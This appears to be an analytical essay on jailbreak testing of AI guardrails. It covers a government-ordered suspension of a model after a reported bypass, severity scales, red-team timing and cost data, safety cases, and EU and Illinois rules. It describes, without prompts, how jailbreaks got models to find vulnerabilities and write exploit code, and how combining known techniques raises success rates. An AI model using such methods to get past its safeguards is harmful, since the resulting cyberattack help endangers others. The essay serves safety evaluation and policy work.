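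Replacing the guarded model can change the result even if the guardrail stays the same. In the earlier example of an attack that worked 5% of the time, the model answered the prompt in 20% of attempts. If the next model answered it in 40%, the attack would work 10% of the time. Anthropic found this kind of shift in Claude Mythos 5.1, which gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than Anthropic's other recent models. A more capable model also makes each successful attack more useful to the attacker.

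Customers also find new uses. A guardrail tested on questions and answers may later have to supervise an agent that runs commands for hours, where many steps that each look ordinary can add up to harm.

After release, there are also far more attackers than there were testers. Suppose red teams work for 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one per 1,000 hours. If 100 million people then get access and one in 50,000 of them spends an hour trying, they will spend 2,000 hours in total and could find about two universal jailbreaks. Most of these people will be less skilled than the red teams, but some may be more skilled.

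### Claude Fable 5 goes offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but much stronger safeguards. Mythos 5 went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak. CyberScoop noted that Anthropic's launch announcement did not specify whether anyone had found partial ones.

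On 12 June the government used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the US and those working for Anthropic. CNAS describes this as the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and the script stopped getting answers at 9:59 pm.

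On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), and Fable 5 came back for users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.

### What the bypass was said to show

The order followed a report from researchers at Amazon. According to Anthropic, they had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

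Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Many less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had given access only to "routine defensive cybersecurity work".

That argument is reasonable for the outputs in the report but less convincing for the technique. A method that gets Fable 5 to find easy vulnerabilities might also get it to find hard ones that weaker models would miss. To rule this out, someone would have to try the method on harder targets, and Anthropic's post does not describe such a test.

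The word "routine" also doesn't fit the exploit code well. When Anthropic later listed what Fable 5's classifiers should stop, it classed exploit development as "high-risk dual use" and explained that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the demonstration gave an attacker nothing new, but it still produced the type of output that the classifiers were supposed to block.

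Anthropic's account changed slightly. The statement of 12 June mentions minor, previously known vulnerabilities and no exploit code. In the version Willison quoted that evening, Anthropic had reviewed "the report". The wording now on Anthropic's site is "a report that we believe is the basis of the government's directive", so Anthropic may not have been certain that it had seen the same evidence as the government.

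There is also a case for the government's order. CNAS reports that the administration attributed the finding to a "highly credible trusted partner", and that the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. An official who receives such a report can't tell within a day whether the bypass is narrow. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model, and Fable 5 is the same model behind a guardrail. If the guardrail had a large hole, waiting could have done much more harm than a few weeks without the product.

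Anthropic objected that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but said this should happen through a transparent process set out in law. It also argued that if every model were recalled over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop.

Anthropic seems right about the general rule, since by December 2025 AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested. A restriction by nationality was also an odd remedy, because a jailbreak works the same way whoever types it. But it is hard to judge from outside whether this finding justified a temporary suspension. Neither Amazon nor the government appears to have published the report, so the public doesn't know which vulnerabilities it covered, how many attempts the technique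 took or what else the technique might have unlocked. The most detailed account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in getting its product restored.

### The retrained classifier

Anthropic trained a new classifier against the behaviour in the report, and the controls ended 18 days after they began. Anthropic says the safeguards now block the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

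Anthropic does not give the number of attempts behind its reported block rate of above 99%. Establishing that rate with 95% confidence takes about 300 attempts, all of them blocked. The figure covers only the reported technique, and a close variant might get through more often. Anthropic adds that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but it gives no error rates from those tests.

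The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't give a number for this either. If programmers sent ten million harmless requests a day, an increase of 0.1 percentage points in the share flagged would affect 10,000 of them. Anthropic had already called the safeguards "stricter than would be ideal" at launch.

*Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports some of the complaints, including that coding tasks were more restricted after the model's return and that basic biology questions were blocked. The coding complaints match what Anthropic said about the new classifier. The biology complaints may have come from a separate safeguard that was there at launch, and nobody measured either problem.

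The system notifies the user of a blocked request and sends it to Opus 4.8 instead of refusing it, which makes false positives less disruptive. But Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, among other models, could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the benefit of the fix is harder to see. The new classifier therefore protects mainly against variants of the technique in which Fable 5 would have outperformed Opus 4.8. By its own reasoning, Anthropic accepted more false positives for a small gain in security. DeepLearning.AI's article describes the extra guardrails as part of the agreement with the government, which may explain the choice.

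### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor one unlocks a request that the classifiers block only as a precaution. A narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic counted every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June as minor.

AISI's result for Fable 5 is harder to interpret. SC Media reports that AISI tested the final launch version and within a few hours found a jailbreak that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two days, AISI had extended the jailbreak to malicious multi-step actions by an agent, but not to entire long tasks.

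This jailbreak seems to have worked across a whole topic, but it could not complete a long attack. Anthropic's claim that no tester found a universal jailbreak depends on its definition, which requires the method to unlock "a wide range of cyber capabilities". In the tests described in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), FAR.AI instead counts an attack as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. A developer could truthfully report no universal jailbreaks under one definition and several under another.

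A jailbreak classified as narrow can also become broader. AISI's jailbreak went from working on single questions to working on an agent's actions in about two days, so a developer who classifies a jailbreak as narrow should check again after someone has tried to extend it.

### Rating severity

In June 2026 the government and Anthropic had no common scale for the Amazon finding. Three proposals have appeared since the order.

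CNAS published its proposal on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to take in reports of jailbreaks, reproduce each attack and its variants, test them on other companies' models, and match the response to the severity. Anthropic's draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, followed in July, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others as partners. The third proposal, the Jailbreak Rating Framework, comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Tom's Hardware calls the framework "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's draft, but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write it.

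| Proposal | What the attacker gains | How easily others can use it | Scale | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS | Danger of the content, number of requests and domains, length of task | How many people can obtain or reproduce it | No numbers | Recommendation to the US government |
| Anthropic | Capability gain, breadth | Ease of weaponisation, discoverability | Level 0 to 4 | Early draft, open to feedback |
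| Frontier Model Forum | Capability gain, scope | Ease of deployment, ease of discovery | Four scores from 0 to 3, combined into a rating from low to critical | Version 1.0, comments until 21 December 2026, not yet recommended for use |

Only CNAS has a separate criterion for task length, which it calls depth. That criterion would suit AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 rather well, because the jailbreak covered many questions but failed on long tasks.

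In Anthropic's draft, reviewers can raise the calculated level, for example if a jailbreak has no near-term fix, but they can't lower it. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

The Amazon bypass would get level 0 on this scale if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, because a finding with no capability gain isn't scored on the other criteria. The rating would then depend on a single criterion, scored by Anthropic, which wants its product back on sale. The rating would rise if an outside tester used the same technique to find a vulnerability that other models miss. CNAS's plan to have government testers reproduce the attack and its variants would have been a good way to check for this.

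A severity rating becomes less accurate over time, just as an error rate does, so it is of little use without a date. Capability gain falls as other tools catch up, because both Anthropic and the Forum measure it against a baseline that changes. On Anthropic's scale, a technique scores zero for discoverability while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, but it gets the full score once someone posts it online, which can happen in an afternoon.

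Successive reports can also be hard to compare when the scale changes. Anthropic writes that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for the successor model, Fable 5.1, whereas the claim in June was that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. The later claim could be weaker, because a universal jailbreak might be rated high instead of critical.

### How many hours does an expert need?

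AISI records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. The rise from ten minutes to seven hours that Davies reported is a factor of 42. The UK government, announcing AISI's first public report on trends in AI, called it a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. These are the main figures in the series, together with the interim results for Fable 5:

| Reported | System | Time | What AISI achieved |
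| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | Models released about six months apart | 10 minutes, then 7 hours | Universal jailbreak |
| December 2025 | Latest models from different providers | About 30 minutes to 5 hours | Jailbreak |
| May 2026 | OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model | About 6 hours | Help with hacking |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | A few hours | Answers to single questions |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | About 2 days | Malicious agent actions over several steps |

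The May figure comes from The Indian Express, which does not name the model. CNAS writes that in April AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, presumably in the same test.

It would be a mistake to conclude that safeguards got slightly worse between the seven-hour result and the six-hour one. If breaks arrive at a constant rate, a single break after six hours is compatible with an average anywhere from 1.6 to 237 hours (the 95% interval). The larger change stands up better. For two systems with the same average, the chance that one particular system would last at least 42 times as long as the other is

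1 / (1 + 42) ≈ 2.3%

so the improvement from ten minutes to seven hours was probably not luck. A team that works through a fixed procedure should have less variable times than this model assumes, which would make the evidence stronger.

Davies found that general capability accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). He attributes improvements in resistance to investment in safeguards, which developers concentrate on certain kinds of misuse. A new release can therefore be easier to jailbreak than its predecessor if its developer puts less effort into safeguards, however capable the model is.

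### Why hours are an imperfect unit

The number of attacks an AISI expert can try in an hour depends on the expert's tools. The Indian Express reports that AISI's team used its own algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts to a chatbot. A person typing one prompt a minute would need 100 hours to send 6,000. Better tools reduce the hours needed to get past a guardrail even if the guardrail stays the same, so a stable number of hours may mean that safeguards improved at about the same pace as the tools.

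Skill also makes a large difference. For its leaderboard, FAR.AI collected more than 60 publicly known techniques and ran 1,000 random combinations of them against each of four models, followed by 500 combinations chosen with an expert's guidance. On xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations (6%) were universal jailbreaks, compared with 385 of the expert-guided ones (77%). On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were 18 (2%) and 231 (46%). Both sets used the same techniques, so the gap comes mostly from knowing which ones to combine.

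Testers' prior knowledge is harder to account for. A team that has spent months on one company's earlier guardrails starts the next test with a good idea of where to look, but the time recorded for that test doesn't include those months. A new kind of task can have the opposite effect, because the recorded time may include work on adapting the test methods. AISI had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks for the Fable 5 test, and it warned that the time taken was "not a measure of the relative robustness" of the safeguards.

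FAR.AI reports the money spent on its search instead of the hours. The search cost about $58 per universal jailbreak found on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,200. Spending is easier to compare between teams than hours, and FAR.AI can repeat the same search on the next release. But a developer can train against a set of public techniques, and the price of a search will change with the price of computing.

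No successes in 1,500 attacks means that fewer than about 0.2% of attacks drawn in the same way would work. Attackers are free to draw theirs in other ways. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a jailbreak that did get help with a cyberattack from GPT-5.6 Sol. (Gleave runs FAR.AI, so this isn't a rival's complaint about the leaderboard.)

Testers could keep their figures useful for longer by recording not just the hours spent but also the number of queries, the money spent, the tools used, and the team's earlier work on the same guardrail. A later reader could then judge whether a change in hours came from the guardrail or from the attackers.

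### When to test again

It makes more sense to tie retests to events such as model updates, with a fixed date as a useful backstop, because models can change faster than any reasonable schedule. In June 2026 the government suspended a version of Claude Fable. Later that year, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* listed Claude Fable 5.2 among the models tested for Gray Swan's new public tracker of AI risks. The suspended version was by then two updates old.

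| Event | What may no longer hold | What to test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New guarded model | Attack success rate and usefulness of the answers | Past breaks on the whole system, then a new red-team exercise |
| Retrained classifier or moved threshold | Miss rate and false positive rate | Past breaks, new variants and recent harmless traffic |
| New tool, language or longer input | Miss rate on the new kind of use | Cases written for that use |
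| Newly published attack | Estimated effort for an attacker | That attack, adapted to the guardrail |
| Sudden change in the number of flags | Share of flags that are correct | A hand-labelled sample of recent traffic |

The past breaks in the table form a regression set, a collection of attacks that once worked and that testers rerun after every change, mainly to catch fixes that make an old attack work again. Suppose the set has 500 attacks, of which the old classifier misses 20 (4%) and the new one misses 30 (6%). If these rates came from two separate samples of 500, the difference could easily be chance. But both classifiers saw the same attacks, so the tester can look at the ones whose results changed. If 15 went from blocked to missed and 5 from missed to blocked, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time if there were no real difference between the classifiers.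 Engineers can also examine the 15 new misses to find out what went wrong.

If engineers also train on the regression set, a good score on it means little, so they should keep some attack strategies out of training. Holding back a random half of the prompts is less useful, because the half used for training would contain near-copies of them.

A developer that keeps its logs can also check whether anyone used a jailbreak technique before it was reported. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it can research jailbreaks. After retraining a classifier, it could run the new version over the stored conversations. Anthropic doesn't say whether it did this with the Amazon technique.

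No guardrail stays unbroken for long, so the speed of repair matters as well as the difficulty of the attack. If attackers take T days on average to find a new way through after each repair, and the developer takes D days to close it, the guardrail has a known hole for a share

D / (T + D)

of the time. With T = 60 and the 18 days that passed between the order and the end of the controls on Fable 5, the share is 23%. A repair in two days would reduce it to 3%. To get the same result without faster repairs, the developer would need a guardrail that held out for about 540 days at a time.

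Anthropic has promised to begin preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, and is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. This should reduce D for jailbreaks that someone reports, but not for those that attackers keep secret. A repair made in two days also leaves little time to measure its effect on harmless requests.

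## What does a passed test allow one to conclude?

If a developer repairs its guardrail and a new red team fails to break it, the developer knows only that this team did not break it with the access and budget it had. To conclude that the risk is acceptable, the developer must also make a claim about outside attackers, who may have better tools, more time and a stronger motive.

Part of the gap is statistical. By the rule of three, 300 failed attempts still leave room for a success rate of about 1%. More attempts would lower that limit, but they wouldn't supply the other premises that the conclusion needs:

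1. The grader would have recognised a break.
2. Users get the same system that the team attacked, with the same thresholds and monitors.
3. The requests in the test represent the help that real attackers would want.
4. The team was at least as skilled, well equipped and determined as those attackers.
5. The model can't cause comparable harm by a route that nobody tested.
6. Most attackers who face this much effort will give up, and the harm from the rest is tolerable.
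7. All of this stays true after release, or the developer notices a change in time to act.

If someone is 95% sure of each of the seven premises, and their doubts are independent, they should be only about 70% sure that all seven hold. A red-team report can support the premises about the grader, the system, the requests and the team. People who study attackers are the ones to judge whether attackers would give up, and the last premise is partly a promise by the developer about its own behaviour.

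### A safety case for safeguards

Engineers call a written argument of this kind a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses a UK defence standard's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The simplest safety case for an AI model is that it isn't capable enough to do the harm. Once it is capable enough, the argument has to rest on the safeguards.

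*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out an argument of the second kind for a hypothetical developer. It builds on AISI's five steps and adds a way to turn red-team results into an estimate of harm. This matters because, as AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains, a developer can base a release decision on a test only if it knows what result corresponds to an acceptable risk.

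The attacker in this safety case is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests, and each red-teamer tries to get the protected assistant to fulfil them, in any order and any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected assistant's answer). Each red-teamer's result is a curve showing how many requests they got fulfilled in a given time.

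Account bans and identity checks on new accounts need separate treatment. Repeatedly banning red-teamers would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks, so the developer instead tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their total. A second team tries to get past the identity checks to work out how much time to add.

The other is patching, which the hypothetical developer does every 24 hours by retraining its safeguards on the jailbreaks it has found. A real novice can use only a few answers a day, so the patch may arrive before a jailbreak has helped them much. But a red-teamer could run through the whole list of requests in an afternoon, so in the test the developer also patches after every three fulfilled requests.

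The developer then combines the curves and extends them into an estimate of the effort that evasion takes. This goes into an "uplift model", which calculates how much the assistant adds to the expected harm per year:

uplift = R_post − R_none

Here R_post is the risk with the protected assistant and R_none the risk with no assistant. Each has the form

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D the average damage of a successful one, f(t) the distribution of the time that attackers invest, and p(t) the chance of success after time t. (The published formula for R_none contains the success curve for the unprotected assistant, apparently by mistake.) The red team's result enters through the curve for the protected assistant:

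p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

A novice using the unprotected assistant makes Q requests per unit of time, so r requests take time r/Q. Evading the safeguards for those requests adds time E(r). The novice therefore reaches the same chance of success E(r) later, and some novices will have given up by then.

The developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below a threshold T, whose value Clymer and colleagues leave to the developer. After release, the red team keeps working and may search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks. If the estimate rises towards T, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues say this time limit is arbitrary.

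### An example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Each year 100 novices attempt the same kind of attack. Of these, 80 are willing to spend one month, 15 are willing to spend four months, and 5 are willing to spend a year. Every month of work adds 0.1 percentage points to a person's chance of success without the assistant, and 1 point with the unprotected assistant. The red team's results imply that a novice needs three months to get past the safeguards, after which the assistant answers everything. Anyone unwilling to spend that long works without it. The developer will accept at most 0.5 extra successful attacks per year.

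| Time they will spend | People | Successes, no assistant | Successes, unprotected assistant | Successes, protected assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 80 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| 4 months | 15 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 12 months | 5 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Total | 100 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.68 |

The protected assistant adds 0.68 − 0.20 = 0.48 successes a year, so it narrowly passes. The safeguards remove all the extra risk from people with one month available, but they prevent only a quarter of the successes by the five most persistent people. The next table changes one input at a time.

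| Change | Extra successes per year |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.48 |
| Evasion takes 6 months | 0.24 |
| Evasion takes 1.5 months | 0.78 |
| Five more people will spend a year | 0.87 |
| Twice as many attempts of every kind | 0.96 |
| The unprotected assistant helps twice as much | 1.08 |
| Evasion takes no time, because someone has published a jailbreak | 1.80 |
| Ten times as many attempts of every kind | 4.80 |

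Doubling or halving the assistant's helpfulness changes the answer more than doubling or halving any other input. But some inputs are far more uncertain than others. Few people attempt attacks like this, and fewer are caught, so an estimate of how many people try could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. An error that large would change the answer more than anything else in the table, and red teaming would not correct it.

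Evasion time is the input that can change fastest. When someone publishes a jailbreak, evasion time falls from three months to almost nothing and the extra risk nearly quadruples. Three months may also be an overestimate, since AISI's experts have needed hours, although a novice working alone would presumably take much longer.

### Do red-teamers represent attackers?

Red-teamers are paid, law-abiding and often bored, so they may miss what a determined attacker would find. Clymer and colleagues reply that the red team doesn't have to resemble the attackers if its members are on average more competent than a novice. Their hypothetical developer hires contractors who have a record of evading safeguards and own no shares in the company, pays them bonuses for raising the risk estimate, and drops those who do much worse than the others. The contractors get everything a novice could get, including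 other AI models, a cash budget and any description of the safeguards that the developer plans to publish.

This is a good answer for novices, provided that the developer does all of it. Anthropic's original bounty paid about $20 per estimated hour of work, far less than the "large sums of money" in the safety case.

The answer doesn't cover skilled attackers. For them, the safety case relies on the claim that the assistant adds risk only through novices, which is based on expert judgment of the model's capabilities. That claim is plausible for a model that mostly repeats what an expert already knows. It would be much harder to defend for a model as capable in cyberattacks as Claude Mythos 5.

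### When a jailbreak spreads

A novice needs no skill at jailbreaking if an expert has posted a method online. The red team's average competence is then irrelevant, because anyone in the world who finds a method can share it.

To guard against this, the developer in the safety case patches jailbreaks it finds online, pays people who report them, and buys them on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay. Clymer and colleagues simulated the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes every safeguard useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices still needed time to carry out their attacks, so a developer that reacts within one month would be quick enough.

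That leaves two months for the developer to notice the jailbreak. A jailbreak that circulates privately for longer would use up the whole margin. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts, but news of a working method might well attract more people. In the invented example, twice as many attempts with no evasion time would add 3.6 successes a year, more than seven times the original figure.

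Withdrawing the assistant is a realistic last resort, as Anthropic showed when it took Fable 5 offline within hours of the government's order. It works only for models that run on the developer's servers, because nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded.

The three-month delay also depends on the kind of harm. Clymer and colleagues concede that if an attacker can cause large-scale harm within days of getting a jailbreak, the developer probably couldn't respond in time, and they leave this problem open. Cyberattacks by AI agents may cause harm that quickly.

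### Proxy questions and expert guesses

Giving red-teamers a list of real questions about building a weapon could itself be dangerous, so developers often use safer substitutes. A guardrail might block the substitutes more reliably than the real questions. Clymer and colleagues allow substitutes if the developer can justify them, for instance by showing that it trained the safeguards to refuse both kinds of request equally thoroughly. They also want the requests to cover every stage of an attack, and they would hide the list from the engineers who build the safeguards.

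But equal training doesn't guarantee equal results. A few people with security clearance could check this more directly by trying the same jailbreaks on a sample of the real questions.

Substitutes can also make a test harder for safeguards to pass. Answers to the substitutes may be available online, so a red-teamer can spot a wrong answer that would have wasted weeks of a novice's time. The most realistic test would penalise red-teamers for submitting wrong answers. In the safety case, they can instead resubmit without a penalty. This tends to overstate what a novice could achieve, which is better for a safety argument than understating it.

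Expert judgment is the only evidence listed for the choice of requests, the assumptions of the uplift model and the values of its inputs. Clymer and colleagues call the result a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that such a model is generally more helpful than none. They suggest using pessimistic values where the true values are unknown, but the resulting errors can multiply. If the formula multiplies five inputs and each is double its true value, the estimated risk is 32 times too high, and the developer might withhold a model that is safe enough. Clymer and colleagues recognise this problem and leave solving it to future work.

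The final number therefore deserves little trust. The argument is more useful because a critic can see which premise to attack, which isn't possible with a statement like "our red team found no universal jailbreak".

### The charge of security theater

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes some uses of red teaming as security theater, meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. The paper reviews the research literature and six exercises described in public reports, including tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4 and two versions of Claude. The exercises had little in common. Some had a specific aim, such as investigating risks to national security, while others looked for anything "harmful". Crowdworkers with limited time tended to attack wherever it was easy, so risks that take more work to expose may have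 gone untested. Only half of the reports included examples of the harmful behaviour the testers found.

Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may use red teaming effectively in private. They object when a company offers it as an answer to every regulatory concern without clearly explaining what the testers looked for or what happened as a result.

All six exercises took place before 2024, and some later reports are better. Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions for anyone who plans or reports a red-team exercise, and Anthropic answers many of them in its papers on its classifiers. But the list also includes the threshold of acceptable risk, and the comparison of Anthropic's four guardrails doesn't give one.

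Red teamers share some of these doubts. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), from Microsoft's red team, acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about how well current efforts work. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that AI red teams focus too narrowly on technical flaws in models, and that red teaming is only a small part of the toolkit developers should use.

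### What independent testers add

A developer that tests its own guardrail chooses the attackers, the questions, the grader and the results to publish, and it loses money if the release is delayed. At each choice, even an honest developer will find the option that allows the release a little more reasonable. In an expert survey cited by Feffer and colleagues, 98% of respondents agreed that AI laboratories should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models.

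An outsider can catch some problems just by reading the report. For example, comparing the reported counts with the definitions showed that Anthropic's claim of "no universal jailbreak" depended on which of two definitions one used. But a sceptic would need more than the report to answer most of their questions.

| Claim in a published report | What a reader can check | What requires access |
| --- | --- | --- |
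| Nobody found a universal jailbreak | Whether the counts match the definition, and how much testing there was | Whether the grader missed any |
| The guardrail refuses 0.05% of traffic | Whether harmless requests get through on the public product | Which requests the guardrail flagged, and how many were harmful |
| A fix blocks over 99% of attempts | Whether the report gives the number of attempts | Whether close variants of the attack get through |
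| The tested system is the one on sale | Almost nothing | Versions, thresholds and account-level monitors |

Unpublished results are the hardest to check. If a company commissions three tests and publishes only the best one, readers cannot tell from the report that the other two took place.

Hiring outsiders removes some of these problems, but the developer usually still chooses and pays them, and a firm that wants to be hired again has a reason to test less aggressively. Outside testers also need more access than a customer has. Without an unprotected version of the model, for example, they can't tell whether a weak answer means the safeguards worked or the model didn't know the answer. Government testers such as AISI don't depend on developers for income, but they depend on them for early access to models.

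A tester tries to break the guardrail, while an auditor checks whether the developer did what it promised. Feffer and colleagues cite a warning from earlier research that red teaming "is not an audit", because people who expect an audit may share less about possible vulnerabilities. The distinction matters legally because the EU requires testing and Illinois will require auditing.

### What European law requires

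Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. Since 2 August 2025, these providers have had to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The article doesn't mention guardrails. Until there is a European standard, providers can use a voluntary code of practice to demonstrate compliance. Those that don't follow the code have to show the European Commission that they comply by other means.

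The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute republishes, says safety mitigations must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking. The provider has to test whether they work as planned, whether anyone has circumvented them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. The more the decision to release a model depends on a safeguard, the more thorough the test must be. The chapter suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days for most risks.

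Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model unless it is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the provider searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) assesses eight developers against these requirements.

The provider also has to give the Commission's AI Office a report that justifies the release, states the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This report is close to a safety case. The public sees much less of it because companies publish high-level summaries of the results and mitigations, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*.

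Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information and access to a model, order a provider to reduce a risk, fine it up to 3% of its global annual turnover, or have a model withdrawn. It prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers only if the discussions aren't enough.

### What Illinois will require

Illinois adopted the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. From 1 January 2028, it requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations to hire an independent auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the similar laws in California and New York do not require this.

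The auditor needs experience with technical experts on the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The developer then has 30 days to publish the audit report, with redactions for trade secrets and security. The fine is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

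These are sensible protections for the auditor's independence, but the audit covers compliance with the Act, which leaves a lot to the developer. The developer must publish a framework that describes how it sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies mitigations, and uses third parties to assess whether the mitigations work. The auditor doesn't have to attack anything, so a developer with a lenient framework and a weak guardrail could pass if it followed its framework and described it honestly.

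Congress could still change this before 2028. A House bill introduced in July 2026 would have stopped states from placing new audit duties on AI developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of its sponsors has since outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws in force. Congress had passed neither by early December, when Keith (2026) described a debate on the subject in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The only federal arrangement is the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September. It includes outside audits, but CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* describes it as voluntary and nonbinding.

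### No pass mark

Neither the EU's rules nor the Illinois Act sets a pass mark for guardrails, such as a maximum miss rate, a maximum attack success rate, or a minimum number of hours that a guardrail must withstand a red team. No number defines "sufficiently robust". When the European code came out, CSET called its safety chapter the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects developers to test their models. But the chapter lets providers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, as long as they do so before release.

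A law that set a maximum miss rate would also have to specify the attacks, because the rate depends on which attacks the tester tries. Developers would then train their guardrails on those attacks. A legal minimum for the number of hours needed to break a guardrail would become easier or harder to meet as attackers' tools changed.

Regulators could instead require each developer to state, before a test begins, which result would stop the release. The European code partly does this by requiring risk tiers in advance, with a safety margin that allows for safeguards being circumvented. But providers define those tiers mainly by what the model can do, so a provider can commit in advance to adding safeguards once a model becomes dangerous without committing to how well those safeguards must perform.
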